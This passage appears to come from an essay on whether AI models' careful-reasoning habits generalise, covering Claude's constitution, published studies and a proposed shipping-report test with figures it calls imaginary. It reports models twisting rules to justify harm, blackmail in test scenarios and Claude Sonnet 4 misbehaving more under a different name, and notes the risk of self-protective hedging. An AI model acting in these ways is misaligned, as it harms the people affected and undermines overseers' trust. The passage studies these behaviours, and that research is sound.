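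Adding explanations to five basic rules improved the models' conduct, but so did adding more detailed rules of the same total length, so their results do not show that reasons are always better than rules. Explanations were better at stopping models from twisting a rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20 percent of cases with the basic rules, 12 percent with the detailed rules and 2 percent with explanations.

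These experiments measure ethical conduct far more than epistemic habits. A model can refuse to blackmail an engineer and still accept the first explanation for a fall in sales. Anthropic also tested its own models, largely with tests it had designed, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other developers may get different results. Li and colleagues' work also comes from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, but other researchers can repeat it more easily because it uses open models and published code.

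### The epistemic aims in Claude's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the principles that Anthropic uses in training, including epistemic aims for its models. In late November 2026, the web version still described these principles as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues want Claude to be calibrated and to base its confidence on evidence, even where official bodies disagree. They also reject "epistemic cowardice", or giving vague answers to avoid controversy.

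Most of the honesty section concerns what Claude tells other people. For example, Claude should not lie, create false impressions or manipulate anyone. Someone could meet all these standards and still think carelessly. The first shop manager was honest when he blamed a rival for falling sales, because he believed it. The constitution comes closest to actively open-minded thinking where it describes honesty as partly "continually tracking the truth" and not deceiving oneself.

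Askell and colleagues warn that even narrow training can affect a model's general character. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that did not serve the user, it might become more concerned with protecting itself than with helping. Training in calibration could go wrong in a similar way, because someone who weighs evidence carefully and someone who wants to avoid blame might both answer "I'm not sure." As with the cheese preferences, training on a set of such answers could teach either trait. Only the careful character would give a definite answer when the evidence was strong.

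Published measurements cover little of this, and developers publish little about calibration. Claude Opus 5 was poorly calibrated on the biology hypotheses. One unfamiliar task is not a fair test of Claude's calibration in general, but it shows that making good calibration a stated aim does not guarantee it. Askell and colleagues caution that Claude's behaviour may not match the ideals they describe.

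To fill the gap, researchers would need to measure whether Claude looks for contrary evidence, and whether training on the constitution makes it do so more often. Asking Claude whether it tracks the truth would not be enough, because models' descriptions of themselves often don't match what they do.

### Predictions for an unfamiliar task under pressure

A model whose epistemic behaviour improves after training may have acquired a general habit, such as checking doubtful explanations wherever they occur. It may instead have acquired a style of expressing doubt and checking claims that appears only when a request resembles those in its training.

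The two differ most clearly when the task is unfamiliar, so researchers could extend the comparison between a trained and an untrained copy of a model to such a task. Suppose the training covers checking doubtful claims in questions and answers, and both copies then work as agents for a shipping company. A report there wrongly blames one port for late deliveries, and a manager who has already accepted that explanation wants the report finished within the hour. The table gives imaginary figures for how often each copy would check the explanation.

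| Situation | Copy without the training | Trained copy, if the habit is general | Trained copy, if the style depends on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind of question, no pressure | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Shipping report, no pressure | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Shipping report, under pressure | 15% | 40% | 15% |
| The same, with a request worded as in training | 20% | 45% | 50% |

Pressure would probably make both copies check less, so a drop under pressure does not by itself count against a general habit. Similarly, a person can be consistently careful and still check a headline less closely than a mortgage. If the habit is general, the trained copy should still check more than the other under pressure. If the style depends on context, that lead should disappear in the shipping task even without pressure, and return when familiar wording appears.

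The persona account allows for an intermediate case, in which a habit is general while the model plays the same character, but a situation could evoke a different one. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 treated their dilemmas as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems do in fiction. In one of the tests, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Researchers could therefore repeat the shipping task after giving the assistant another name. If the trained copy then checked the report less often while the other copy did not change, the habit would belong more to the character called Claude than to the model as a whole.
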